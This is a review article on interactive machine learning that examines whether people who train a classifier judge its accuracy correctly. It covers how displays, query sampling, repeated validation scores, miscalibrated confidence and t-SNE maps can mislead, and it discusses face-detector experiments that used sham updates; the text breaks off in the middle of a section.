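# Do people who steer a classifier's training judge its accuracy correctly, or does the display mislead them?

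## What it means to steer a classifier and to trust it correctly

A classifier is a computer program that assigns items to categories, such as spam or not spam, hockey or baseball. Most classifiers come from machine learning. A developer collects examples, each with a label giving its correct category, and an algorithm fits a statistical model to them, so nobody writes the sorting rules by hand. Traditionally, specialists do this in long rounds, and the people who want the classifier mostly supply data and comments. In interactive machine learning, those people do more of the work themselves. They give the model a few examples or corrections, see on a screen what changed, and repeat. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, describe the updates as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes at once, in one respect and by a small amount. They trace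 the term "interactive machine learning" to Fails and Olsen, whose 2003 program Crayons let people with no background in machine learning teach a computer to pick out part of a photograph by painting over the areas it had got wrong.

Steering means changing a classifier in this way, and the display is whatever the screen shows about the classifier. Somebody who steers has to keep judging how good the classifier has become to decide whether to carry on, stop or put it to use. She needs to know its true accuracy, which is the share of cases it gets right on the data she will use it on, but she has only the display and her memory of the corrections she made.

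### One turn of the loop

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) describe a program of this kind, EluciDebug, in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. At the start of their experiment, it had five labelled messages for each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones.

The turn begins with a prediction, which EluciDebug makes with a naive Bayes model that ignores word order. For each sport, the model multiplies the share of labelled messages in that sport's folder by the probability of each relevant word in the new message, estimated from how often the word occurs in the folder. It predicts the sport with the larger product. As an invented example, suppose the folders are the same size and a message contains two words that the model uses. "Stanley" has a probability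 of 3% in hockey and 1% in baseball, and "player" has 2% in both. The ratio of the products is three to one, so the screen shows "hockey" with a classifier confidence of 75%.

The user can then file the message under hockey, which adds it to the labelled examples, or drag a bar to make "stanley" count for more. Dragging the bar adds imaginary occurrences of the word to the hockey folder. If this raises the word's probability there to 9% and the rest stays roughly the same, the recalculated odds are nine to one for hockey, and the screen shows about 90% with a green arrow pointing up. The message is no more about hockey than before, and the arrow doesn't show whether the classifier now sorts other messages better.

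In *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, Dudley and Kristensson (2018) divide the screen of an interactive machine learning system into four parts: for reviewing individual outputs, giving feedback, inspecting the model as a whole, and tracking progress to decide whether to stop. They note that most experimental systems lack the last part because a timer or a fixed set of data ends the session. Many participants in experiments therefore never have to decide when to stop training, which is the decision that makes accuracy matter to a real user.

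### Ways of steering and kinds of display

A user of the message sorter could steer it in several ways:

- label messages that the program picks out and asks about;
- browse the folders and correct the outputs that look wrong;
- edit the features, meaning the properties the model uses, by adding a word, deleting one or changing its weight;
- edit the training data, for instance by removing a mislabelled message or adding new ones.

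How people steer a classifier affects how much of its work they see. In the EluciDebug experiment, 37 people could steer only by labelling. On average, each labelled 182 messages and opened messages 296 times. Another 40 people could also edit the classifier's words. They averaged 47 messages labelled and 151 openings, and put much of their effort into the word list, adding 34.5 words and removing 8.2 on average. This second group had explanations to look at, but had seen about half as many messages to judge the classifier by.

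With large language models, people can also steer a classifier by describing the categories in plain words. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, had 37 non-programmers build filters for unwanted YouTube comments by labelling examples, writing rules and writing prompts for a language model. Some participants pasted misclassified comments into their prompts as examples, so prompting and labelling overlap in practice.

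Displays vary at least as much. Each kind leaves the user something to work out for herself.

| Display | What the user of the message sorter sees | What remains for her to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | "Hockey" beside the message | How often such labels are right |
| Confidence number or bar | "Hockey, 75%" | Whether messages marked 75% are right three times in four |
| Scatter plot | One dot per message, higher for higher confidence | Which of the high dots are errors |
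| Two-dimensional map of the data | Similar messages close together, coloured by predicted sport | Whether neighbours on the map really belong together |
| Highlighted words | "Stanley" in the hockey colour | Whether the word is a good guide in other messages |
| Running score | "46 of 50 correct" | Which 50 messages, and who chose them |

The same information can look different from one chart to the next. Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023), in *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, drew the output of one simulated film classifier in four forms. Their dot chart shows each film's probability by height, and their map of the data shows it by the size of a dot. Their bar chart reduces it to a solid outline for high confidence and a dashed one for low. Sacha, Sedlmair and colleagues (2017), in *What You See Is What You Can Change*, liken the visual interface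 to a lens between the analyst and the model. The comparison holds in both directions, since the user also acts through the display. When she drags a dot across the screen, the software has to translate the movement into a change to the data, the weights or the model.

### Where a score comes from

A classifier usually does better on the examples that shaped it than on new ones, so developers split their data into three sets. The algorithm fits the model to the training set. While changing the model, developers score it repeatedly on the development set, which many authors call the validation set. They hold back the test set until the end and use it for the final score. They need this third set because the development score gradually stops being a fair test as they keep trying to raise it. For example, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) randomly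 divides 145,461 daily weather records into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

People who build a classifier for themselves seldom have a test set. Dudley and Kristensson relay a warning that these users may also have trouble choosing one that resembles their future data. Many instead rely on direct testing, trying inputs by hand and watching what happens. For example, users of Wekinator, a program for making gesture-controlled musical instruments, wave an arm and listen to the sound it produces.

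Measured accuracy also depends on who decides which labels are correct. For hockey and baseball, the correct label is the newsgroup that a message came from. Wang and colleagues had no such record for unwanted comments, so each participant first labelled 100 comments by hand, and accuracy in that study means agreement with the participant's own earlier labels. Crisan and colleagues gave *Die Hard* the label "holiday film" and the prediction "action". Of their 20 participants, 60% thought it purely an action film and 35% thought it both. A person can disagree with a measured accuracy simply because she disagrees with the labels.

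### When the program picks the examples

In active learning, the program chooses which items the person labels. The model first scores the unlabelled pool. A rule called the query policy then selects a small batch, the person labels it, the model retrains, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule applies. The most common policy is uncertainty sampling, which selects the items whose predicted labels are least certain. With the 1,185 unlabelled messages, for example, it would show the user a message scored 51% hockey long before one scored 98%. Another policy trains several models and selects the items on which their predictions differ.

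A policy that chooses which messages a person labels is meant to save labelling effort, and it often does. But it also determines which outputs the person sees, and those are not a representative sample of the messages the classifier will be used on later. Answering questions can also distract people. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people taught a robot that kept asking for labels. The participants found the questions annoying, and some reported losing track of what they were teaching.

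Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work with language technology and obtained details of 33 recent projects that used active learning with human annotators. Of these projects, 39% stopped when the budget ran out and 30% stopped after scoring the model on held-out data. Most projects evidently did not use a held-out score to decide when to stop, though those that ran out of money may still have tested their models afterwards. This leaves much to the impressions of the people involved, who may now have less to base them on. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, covers systems in which the language model itself selects or writes the examples and labels them.

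### Estimates, ratings and reliance

Researchers have three main ways to measure how people judge a classifier. They can ask people to estimate its accuracy as a percentage, measure trust with a questionnaire about whether it is reliable or competent, or measure reliance by watching whether people keep or change its outputs. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) used the first two. Participants reviewed images in rounds of 30 and estimated the system's accuracy after each round, without counting. At the end, they rated statements about its reliability and competence on a seven-point scale.

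These measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose the message sorter files 80 of every 100 messages correctly, and its user puts the figure at 72 but leaves every message where the program filed it. Her low estimate suggests that she trusts the program too little, while her acceptance of all 20 errors suggests that she trusts it too much. Her estimate and her behaviour may still be consistent. If she never opens the messages, she cannot tell which are misfiled, and by her own estimate moving any given message would be a mistake 72% of the time. The same behaviour would be careless if she could spot the errors at a glance.

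If a classifier is right 80% of the time, someone who estimates its accuracy at 72% is off by 8 percentage points. The same person could give it almost any trust rating, and no point on a seven-point scale would be the correct answer. Trust ratings can therefore show that one group trusts a system more than another does, but not which group is closer to the truth.

There is some evidence that people's stated trust in predictions and their use of them diverge in practice. Nizri and colleagues showed people rain forecasts or loan predictions in several versions. The probabilities all came from the same underlying model, but some versions adjusted them. Excluding a control version with random outcomes, trust ratings did not differ significantly between versions. People's decisions clearly did, and they followed the stated probabilities more closely in one version than in the others. Participants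 did not steer a model in that experiment, and following a prediction closely is not the same as relying on it wisely. Still, a researcher who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that the display made no difference.

### What correct trust would look like

The standard account of trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour that also depends on factors such as workload, lack of time and the person's confidence in her own ability.

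Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Over-trust exceeds what the machine can do and leads to misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under-trust, which they call distrust, falls short of what the machine can do and leads people to reject a machine that would have helped them, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers.

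A user can judge a classifier's overall accuracy correctly and still not know where it fails. Suppose the message sorter is right on 95% of hockey messages and 65% of baseball messages, with equal numbers of each. A user who estimates its accuracy at 80% is exactly right, but she can't tell from that figure that she should check the baseball folder. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. They also describe temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. This is unusually hard to achieve in interactive training, where the classifier may change after every click. Fully calibrated trust therefore means confidence and reliance that match true accuracy both overall and from case to case, and numerical measures exist for both.

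An experiment can test both possibilities. If people who steer judge accuracy correctly, their estimates should rise and fall with true accuracy, they should overrule wrong outputs more often than right ones, and their estimates should stay the same when the display changes without adding information. If the display misleads them, changing it should shift their estimates or their reliance on the classifier even when true accuracy stays the same. The task itself might have a similar effect, for instance if correcting errors makes errors easier to remember.

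Both predictions can come true for the same person. Early on, the message sorter makes obvious mistakes, and its user correctly estimates that it is right about 60% of the time. Two hours later, its running score on the messages she has labelled is 97%, and she takes that as its accuracy, but it gets only 85% of new messages right. She is right that the classifier has improved, but she overestimates by how much.

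The second prediction is hard to test on people who are really steering, because steering changes the classifier's accuracy, which the experimenter needs to hold constant. The experimenter can use a sham update, telling participants that the model is learning from their input while showing everyone the same prepared outputs. This keeps true accuracy fixed, but participants never see a correction take effect. If the model really retrains, they can see that happen, but each participant then judges a different classifier with a different true accuracy.

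## Why a display can differ from true accuracy

A user can misjudge a classifier's accuracy even when everything on its screen is correct. The error can come from which items she sees, how a score was produced, how a confidence bar is calculated, how a map is laid out, or how she remembers what she saw. Some of these causes lead her to overestimate accuracy, and others to underestimate it.

### Seeing the wrong sample

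Suppose that 80% of the messages in a mailbox are easy for the message sorter and 20% are hard. It files 97% of the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones correctly. Its true accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind is:

0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 62% = 77.6% + 12.4% = 90%

If uncertainty sampling shows the user only hard messages, she sees the classifier get 62% of them right. If she assumes these messages are typical, she underestimates the classifier's overall accuracy by 28 percentage points.

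Telling her that the queries are hard helps only a little. The hard messages contribute 12.4 points to true accuracy, and the easy ones, which she never sees, could contribute anything from 0 to 80, so as far as she can tell, true accuracy could be anywhere from 12.4% to 92.4%. She may guess that it is near the top of that range, but she can't check. She can also miss real progress, because if a round of training raises accuracy on easy messages from 85% to 97%, true accuracy rises from 80.4% to 90% while she still sees 62%.

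*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) warned that showing people only low-confidence items might lead them to mistrust a system, and tested this by varying the query policy. Other ways of choosing items raise the user's estimate of accuracy. A user who opens only the messages with the longest confidence bars sees something close to 97%. A user who tests the classifier directly by typing in the plainest hockey message she can think of probably does too. Someone who searches the folders for mistakes will find them, and may again estimate too low.

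The same labelled messages can make a classifier's accuracy look too low at first and too high later. Suppose a program selects 50 hard messages for a user to label and has classified 31 of them correctly, or 62%. After she labels all 50 and the model retrains on them, it gets 48 right, so a running score on those messages would show 96%. Neither figure estimates the model's 90% accuracy on her whole mailbox, which only a random sample of the mailbox would do.

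### Choosing the best of many scores

A development set that resembles the future data avoids this problem, but the score still depends on which items the set contains. If a classifier has a true accuracy of 77% and the development set has 100 messages, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy, is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 100), or about 4.2 points. The score is as likely to be too high as too low, so it does not bias the user's belief in either direction.

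The score tends to be too high once she uses it to choose between classifiers. Suppose she tries 20 variants by adding or deleting words, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 77%. If their scores are independent, the highest will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or about 8 points, above the true accuracy. The screen then shows about 85% for the variant she keeps, but that variant still classifies 77% of new messages correctly. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a check on model updates, explains that the validation score of a single model fixed in advance is unbiased, while the score of the best of many candidates is the highest of many noisy scores.

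The error depends more on the number of items than on the number of attempts. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calculates that when true accuracy is 86%, the best of 50 independent scores on 200 items would average 91.2%. That is about 5 points too high, a smaller error than in the example above despite more than twice as many attempts. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies rankings of language models, finds that a ranking built from half the tasks has about √2 times the bias. By that factor, the user's 8-point error would grow to about 11 points with 50 development messages instead of 100.

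The example assumes that the variants are equally good, which is close to the worst case. If one variant is clearly better than the rest, it will win regardless of luck, so winning doesn't suggest that it was lucky. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows mathematically that the bias builds up while the candidates are close and becomes negligible once one leads.

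The assumption of independent scores is even less realistic, because two message sorters that differ by one word file nearly every message the same way. Part of the luck in their scores is therefore shared. If the 100 messages happen to be easy, all the variants score too high, but this doesn't affect which one she picks. A variant can beat the others only on messages that it gets right and they get wrong. The more errors the variants share, the fewer such messages there are, and the less luck she can select for by picking the top scorer.

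Let *p* be the true accuracy of every variant and *d* the share of items that only one of any two variants gets right. To a good approximation, the excess is the excess for independent scores multiplied by √(*d* / (2*p*(1 − *p*))).

| Items on which two variants differ, out of 100 | Average excess of the best of 20 scores |
|---|---|
| 35 (independent errors) | 7.9 points |
| 15 | 5.1 points |
| 4 | 2.6 points |

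Real classifiers share many of their errors. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That corresponds to the middle row of the table. They give this similarity as one reason why years of reusing the same ImageNet scores did little harm.

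Choosing a model by its test score can inflate its reported accuracy only slightly. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined automated model searches on 58 classification datasets. Picking the candidate with the best test score, rather than the best score on a separate validation set, raised the reported accuracy by 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 points with 80. A standard theoretical bound would have allowed an increase of 1.30 points.

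These results are only partly reassuring for someone training a personal classifier. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a score there is about 0.2 points, roughly a twentieth of the standard error on her 100 messages. And if those messages happen to be 4 points too easy, every variant she tries will look about 4 points too good for the whole session, even if the variants make many of the same errors.

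Besides choosing among variants, she can open the development messages that the classifier got wrong and edit the classifier's words until those messages come out right. Each later variant then depends on earlier scores. Mania and colleagues compare the mathematical limits on error with and without this kind of dependence. For *k* models chosen without looking at *n* test items, the possible error grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). For a simple strategy that combines models according to their earlier scores, it can grow as √(*k* / *n*). Going from 20 variants to 80 raises the first limit by about a fifth and doubles the second. Few people would come near the second limit by editing words, since it describes a strategy that exploits the scores systematically.

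Using a score repeatedly clearly raises people's estimate of a classifier's accuracy. For *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2022) gave a questionnaire to 27 people with machine learning experience. The answers included a worry that visual steering might push users to "fish" for the results they want. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) found a gap between development and test scores when people selected a classifier's features.

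### Confidence that is too high or too low

Like samples and scores, a confidence bar can mislead. It shows a separate probability for each message, but the classifier calculates that probability from assumptions that may be wrong.

The naive Bayes model in the message sorter treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. In the earlier example, "Stanley" alone gave odds of three to one for hockey, or 75%. Suppose "Cup" is also three times as common in hockey messages, and the two words always appear together. The second word then adds no information, but the model still multiplies the ratios and gets nine to one. The screen shows 90%, although only 75% of messages with this phrase are about hockey. A third word that always accompanied the other two would raise the displayed figure to 96% without changing the true share.

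The classifier labels the message "hockey" whether its confidence is 75%, 90% or 96%, so the error in the confidence doesn't change its accuracy. A classifier can therefore be as accurate as its user hopes on some messages and far less accurate than its confidence bars suggest on others, while the labels she sees stay the same.

Steering can also distort the model's confidence directly by changing the share of labelled messages in each folder. If the user finds hockey messages easier to recognise and labels 40 of them but only 10 about baseball, the model starts from odds of four to one for hockey. A message whose words are equally likely in both categories then gets a confidence of 80% for hockey, even if the mailbox holds equal numbers of both. The bars are too long for hockey and too short for baseball. An active learning program that repeatedly selects messages from one category for labelling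 could skew the bars in the same way.

Different algorithms distort probabilities in different directions. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that naive Bayes pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, while boosted decision trees, which add up many small sets of yes-or-no rules, push them away from both ends. The neural networks they tested were well calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported that newer and much larger networks were more accurate than older ones but also overconfident. A user who has learned how far to trust the bars in one program can't assume that the bars in another program, or in the same program after an update, deserve the same trust.

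How the bars affect her judgment depends on how she uses them. If she averages them to estimate the classifier's accuracy, her estimate will be too high when the model is overconfident and too low when it is underconfident. If she uses them only to decide which messages to check first, miscalibration matters less, because the bars may still put the messages in roughly the right order.

### Maps that exaggerate or hide separation

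Programs such as t-SNE and UMAP can show each email as a dot on a two-dimensional map, even though an email has thousands of measurable properties, one for each word in the vocabulary. They are designed to keep each item close to its nearest neighbours, but they lose most other information about distance. When the map shows hockey and baseball messages as two well-separated groups, it looks as though a classifier could hardly confuse them.

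Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the gap between groups in a t-SNE plot does not indicate how far apart they are in the original data. For each item, t-SNE converts the distances to all other items into affinities that add up to one. The affinity of an item at distance *D* is proportional to exp(−*D*² / 2σ²), where σ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches. t-SNE then moves the dots until the affinities on the screen match these as closely as possible.

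If every squared distance grows by the same constant, each of these terms shrinks by the same factor, which cancels when the program divides by their sum. The affinities stay the same, and so does the map. In an invented example, messages about the same sport lie 1 unit apart and messages about different sports lie 2 units apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.20 units. Messages about different sports are now only 1.5% farther apart than messages about the same sport, instead of twice as far, but t-SNE still draws the same two clusters.

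Bergam and colleagues built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The islands on the impostor's map still reflect some real structure, because the impostor keeps the order of each item's neighbours. They also produced the opposite error, where adding a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters made the clusters disappear from the map. Even when two groups are only slightly apart, an algorithm may find a reliable boundary between them, so the width of the gap is poor evidence about accuracy.

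A second distortion affects the items that a classifier is most likely to get wrong. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, moved a point in small steps from the centre of one cluster to the centre of another and tracked its place on a t-SNE map. Near the midpoint, moving it from 47% to 48% of the way made it jump from one cluster to the other on the map. Items that lie between two categories therefore end up inside one of them. With photographs, the map put pictures that were ambiguous to a neural network into clean clusters. It also placed some close-ups of textures, which belonged to none of the network's categories, among the deer, trucks and cars. This raises people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy, because the doubtful cases no longer look doubtful.

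Colour can make this worse. If the program colours each dot by its predicted sport, a hockey message that the classifier has mistaken for baseball may sit among baseball messages in the baseball colour, so the error itself makes the map look tidy.

Drawing the map several times and trusting what stays the same can mislead even a careful user. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP repeatedly on 31 datasets. On one dataset, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On another, a single shapeless cloud of random points, 1,000 runs gave nearly identical maps, all with dense and sparse patches that reflected only noise.

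People use these maps to judge things the maps don't show. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers that used such maps for data analysis, including 75 that used t-SNE and 31 that used UMAP. Both methods are good for finding an item's neighbours or spotting groups, but they exaggerate the distance between classes. Researchers nevertheless used them to judge how well classes separate, a common task when explaining how a classifier behaves. In 44% of the papers, researchers gave no reason for choosing their mapping method. Three of the 12 practitioners Jeon and colleagues interviewed said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticise a less familiar method.

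A display's visual appeal may also mislead people about accuracy. In a user study, *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that practitioners tended to prefer visually striking maps to faithful ones, especially when colours marked the categories and viewing time was short. Both conditions are common in interactive training. But the study measured which maps people chose and did not test whether they thought a classifier was accurate. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review of the field, notes that user studies of any kind have been rare.

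Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, defend maps of single-cell data against a claim that they are arbitrary. They agree that the maps lose the original distances, but show that the maps can preserve neighbourhoods and classes well enough to be useful to biologists. For the message sorter, this suggests using the map to find groups of similar messages to label, and measuring the sorter's accuracy another way.

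### Memory, first impressions and having a say

In the cases so far, users misjudged accuracy because they took the display at face value. Psychology gives reasons to expect errors even when the display shows a representative sample and correct numbers. The classic experiments behind these ideas did not involve training a classifier, so their implications for steering are predictions.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed in *Availability* (1973) that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of 99 participants, 80 wrongly said that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. Effort can also make things memorable. Slamecka and Graf found in *The Generation Effect* (1978) that people remember words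 they produced themselves better than words they only read.

A user who corrects a misfiled message has to read it, decide where it belongs and enter the right label. A correctly filed message may need only a glance. If she remembers the errors she corrected more easily, she should underestimate the classifier's accuracy. The effect should be weaker in a program that makes her type a label for every message, including those filed correctly, because both kinds then take the same effort.

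Research on automation suggests two more reasons why people judge a classifier harshly. Iuzzolino and colleagues describe work by Yang and others in which people's trust fell more after a bad recommendation than it rose after a good one. People also judged a system's mistakes more severely on tasks they could do well themselves. Sorting hockey from baseball is such a task for anyone who follows either sport.

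First impressions could raise or lower people's estimate of a classifier's accuracy. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attributed these results to anchoring, in which people work out the first few steps and then adjust too little from there. Maps may be open to a similar effect. Iuzzolino and colleagues cite an experiment by Valdez and others in which people judged the separation of classes in the same scatter plot differently depending on which plots they had seen before.

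Most classifiers start badly and improve, so anchoring predicts that people who watch the whole process will estimate accuracy too low. It also predicts that people who happen to begin with a run of easy items will estimate it too high. Experiments need to distinguish anchoring from simply averaging all the results. If the message sorter gets 60 of the first 100 messages right and 90 of the next 100, it has been right 75% of the time overall. A user who answers "75%" has remembered the results accurately and weighted them equally. Her mistake is to include results from an earlier version of the classifier.

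Having a say makes people more accepting of a procedure or a model. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley had an experimenter set work goals for students. Students who could give their opinion beforehand found the procedure fairer than students who had no chance to speak, and so did even those who could speak only after the goal was final. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

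If this holds for steering, people who can correct a classifier should give it higher trust ratings and rely on it more, perhaps even when a sham update ignores their corrections. It is less clear that they would also estimate its accuracy as higher. Someone may accept a decision because she had a part in it and still think it is as likely to be wrong as before.

When people correct a classifier's errors, remembering those errors may lower their trust in it, while having a say may raise it. The theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger, so an experiment that compares people who correct a classifier with people who only watch it could find lower trust, higher trust or no difference. Finding no difference could mean that neither effect occurred or that the two cancelled out.

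## Experiments on whether giving corrections changes what people believe

When a classifier learns from corrections, people who correct it end up judging a better classifier than people who only watch. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues measured this improvement in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020). Their participants reviewed 20 emails that a weak classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. The classifier got 76.5% of a separate test set right. After the sessions, the researchers updated copies of it with each person's input. Labels for the 20 emails raised average accuracy to 83.6%, and lists of useful words raised it to 86.2%. If participants had seen these updated classifiers, they would have been right to rate them higher, and the researchers could not have told how much of the increase came from the act of correcting.

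Sham updates avoid this problem by keeping true accuracy fixed. Any difference in average belief between randomly formed groups must then come from chance, from what people did or from what the experimenter told them. People in earlier studies had preferred systems they could control, but this may have been only because their control had improved those systems. Honeycutt and colleagues chose sham updates for this reason.

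A drawback of the method is that participants have to believe the story, and those who do could reasonably think less of a classifier that kept making mistakes they had already corrected.

### Correcting boxes around faces

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, analysed responses from 153 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw photographs with boxes supposedly drawn by an AI face detector, but the researchers had placed the boxes by hand. Each of the three rounds had 30 images, 20 of people and 10 of things such as animals or empty scenery. The output was wrong for 18 of the 90 images. In about half of these, a box marked something that was not a face, and in the rest, a face had no box.

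All 153 participants marked each of the detector's outputs as right or wrong, and 78 of them also had to correct the errors by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the detector would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. They told the other 75 that their answers would go to the research team at the end.

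The researchers also varied when the errors appeared. For some people, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over the three rounds. For others it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%. After each round, participants estimated the detector's accuracy in that round, and the researchers compared each estimate with the true figure.

People who corrected boxes gave lower estimates than people who only marked outputs right or wrong (F(1,147) = 6.99, p < 0.01). The F value compares the gap between the groups with the ordinary spread within each group. If correcting made no difference, a value this large would occur in fewer than one experiment in 100. The gap is modest, at about 0.44 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had corrected boxes would give the lower estimate about 62% of the time.

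Missed errors are unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups. Everyone had just marked every output, and the researchers excluded the four people who recognised fewer than 75% of either the errors or the correct outputs. The remaining participants mostly knew whether the detector was right on each image, but they differed in how they later combined those judgments into an overall estimate of its accuracy.

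Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting errors made the errors easier to remember, as research on availability predicts. They also suggest that people may have found the corrections annoying and rated the detector lower because of it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no participants had to do equal work on the correct outputs.

The comparison also doesn't show which group's estimates were closer to the classifier's true accuracy. A lower estimate would be an improvement if the people who only marked outputs had guessed too high. Honeycutt and colleagues describe the 2020 result as underestimation in their 2026 paper, but the F test shows only that the groups differed.

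Participants were good at noticing changes in the detector's accuracy. At the end, they rated how it had changed, and the true pattern accounted for about 40% of the variation in their ratings. People who had corrected boxes did not differ detectably from the others on this question, so although they gave lower estimates of accuracy, they could still tell whether the detector was getting better or worse.

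Participants' trust ratings were less sensitive to changes in the detector's accuracy. Participants rated three statements, such as "The system performs reliably", on a seven-point scale. Correcting boxes lowered these ratings by about 0.46 standard deviations (F(1,147) = 7.61, p < 0.01). But people whose detector finished at 90% accuracy did not trust it detectably more than people whose detector finished at 70%. Every version of the detector was right 80% of the time overall, so this result makes sense if people thought the detector never changed, but less sense if they believed it was learning.

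People tend to trust human decisions more when they have a say in them, so the researchers expected people who corrected a detector and saw it improve to trust it more. Compared with those who saw constant accuracy, these participants agreed more strongly that the system had used their input correctly, by about 0.73 standard deviations. They credited their corrections with an improvement the researchers had scheduled in advance. But the gap in estimated accuracy between people who gave corrections and people who did not was about as large when accuracy rose as when it fell, as far as the test could detect.

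### Separating the corrections from the promise of learning

In the 2020 experiment, the people who corrected boxes were also the only ones who heard that the detector was learning. They may have expected fewer errors in the next round and rated the detector lower when the errors continued. If so, the gap between their ratings and the others' should have been largest where accuracy fell. The researchers found no sign of this, but with only about 25 people in each combination of conditions, they could easily have missed it.

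Honeycutt and colleagues separated these two factors in Experiment 1 of their July 2026 paper. They used the same face detector at a constant 80% accuracy and divided 107 people into four groups:

- people who marked outputs right or wrong and heard nothing about learning;
- people who marked outputs and heard that the detector was learning from their answers;
- people who also corrected boxes but heard nothing about learning;
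- people who corrected boxes and heard that the detector was learning.

The researchers collected new data only for the two middle groups and took the data for the other two from the 2020 experiment. This doesn't bias either of the main comparisons, because both sides of each comparison combine one old group and one new group. But Experiment 1 is not an independent repetition, because many of the people in it had already contributed to the 2020 finding.

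Correcting boxes had no statistically significant effect on estimated accuracy. The researchers report F(1,103) = 3.71 and p = 0.050, but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.057. Hearing that the detector was learning had almost no effect (F(1,103) = 0.17, p = 0.676). Neither factor significantly affected trust ratings. People who corrected boxes rated the detector's change more negatively than people who only marked outputs. This was the only significant difference, and it only just passed the usual threshold (F(1,103) = 3.95).

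The researchers nevertheless write in the abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in a task with objectively correct answers. The 2020 experiment supports this, but the new test does not. They also describe the difference in perceived accuracy in Experiment 1 as significant in the introduction, which their analysis contradicts.

Experiment 1 does not refute the 2020 result. The gap in estimated accuracy was about 0.38 standard deviations, close to the 0.44 found in 2020, and an experiment with 107 people would detect an effect of the 2020 size only about 60% of the time. Together, the two results are compatible with correcting having a modest effect on estimated accuracy, but its effect on trust is less certain.

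The finding that the promise of learning made no difference is weaker than it looks, because many of the people who heard the promise were probably unconvinced or believed that the detector was learning the wrong things. When the researchers asked them whether the system correctly used their feedback, the average answer was 4.71 on a seven-point scale (standard deviation 1.56), not far above the neutral 4.

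Some of Honeycutt's participants who heard no promise may have expected the classifier to learn anyway. Smith-Renner and colleagues surveyed 60 people who had given their weak email classifier no input, and 47% expected it to do better on new emails. When shown an email the classifier had already got wrong, 53% predicted that it would now classify that email correctly. One participant explained that such programs "get better as they function". Only 13% gave the correct reason for expecting no improvement, that the classifier had nothing to learn from. If Honeycutt's participants had similar ideas, the groups with and without the promise may have believed much the same thing.

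In both face experiments, even the comparison group had to judge every output. The researchers compared correcting errors with marking them, and no group only watched. Correcting could have a larger effect when compared with passive viewing.

### Textbook passages instead of photographs

In Experiment 1, estimates fell slightly from the first round to the third in all groups, although accuracy stayed at 80%. When Honeycutt and colleagues repeated the procedure with text, they found the opposite.

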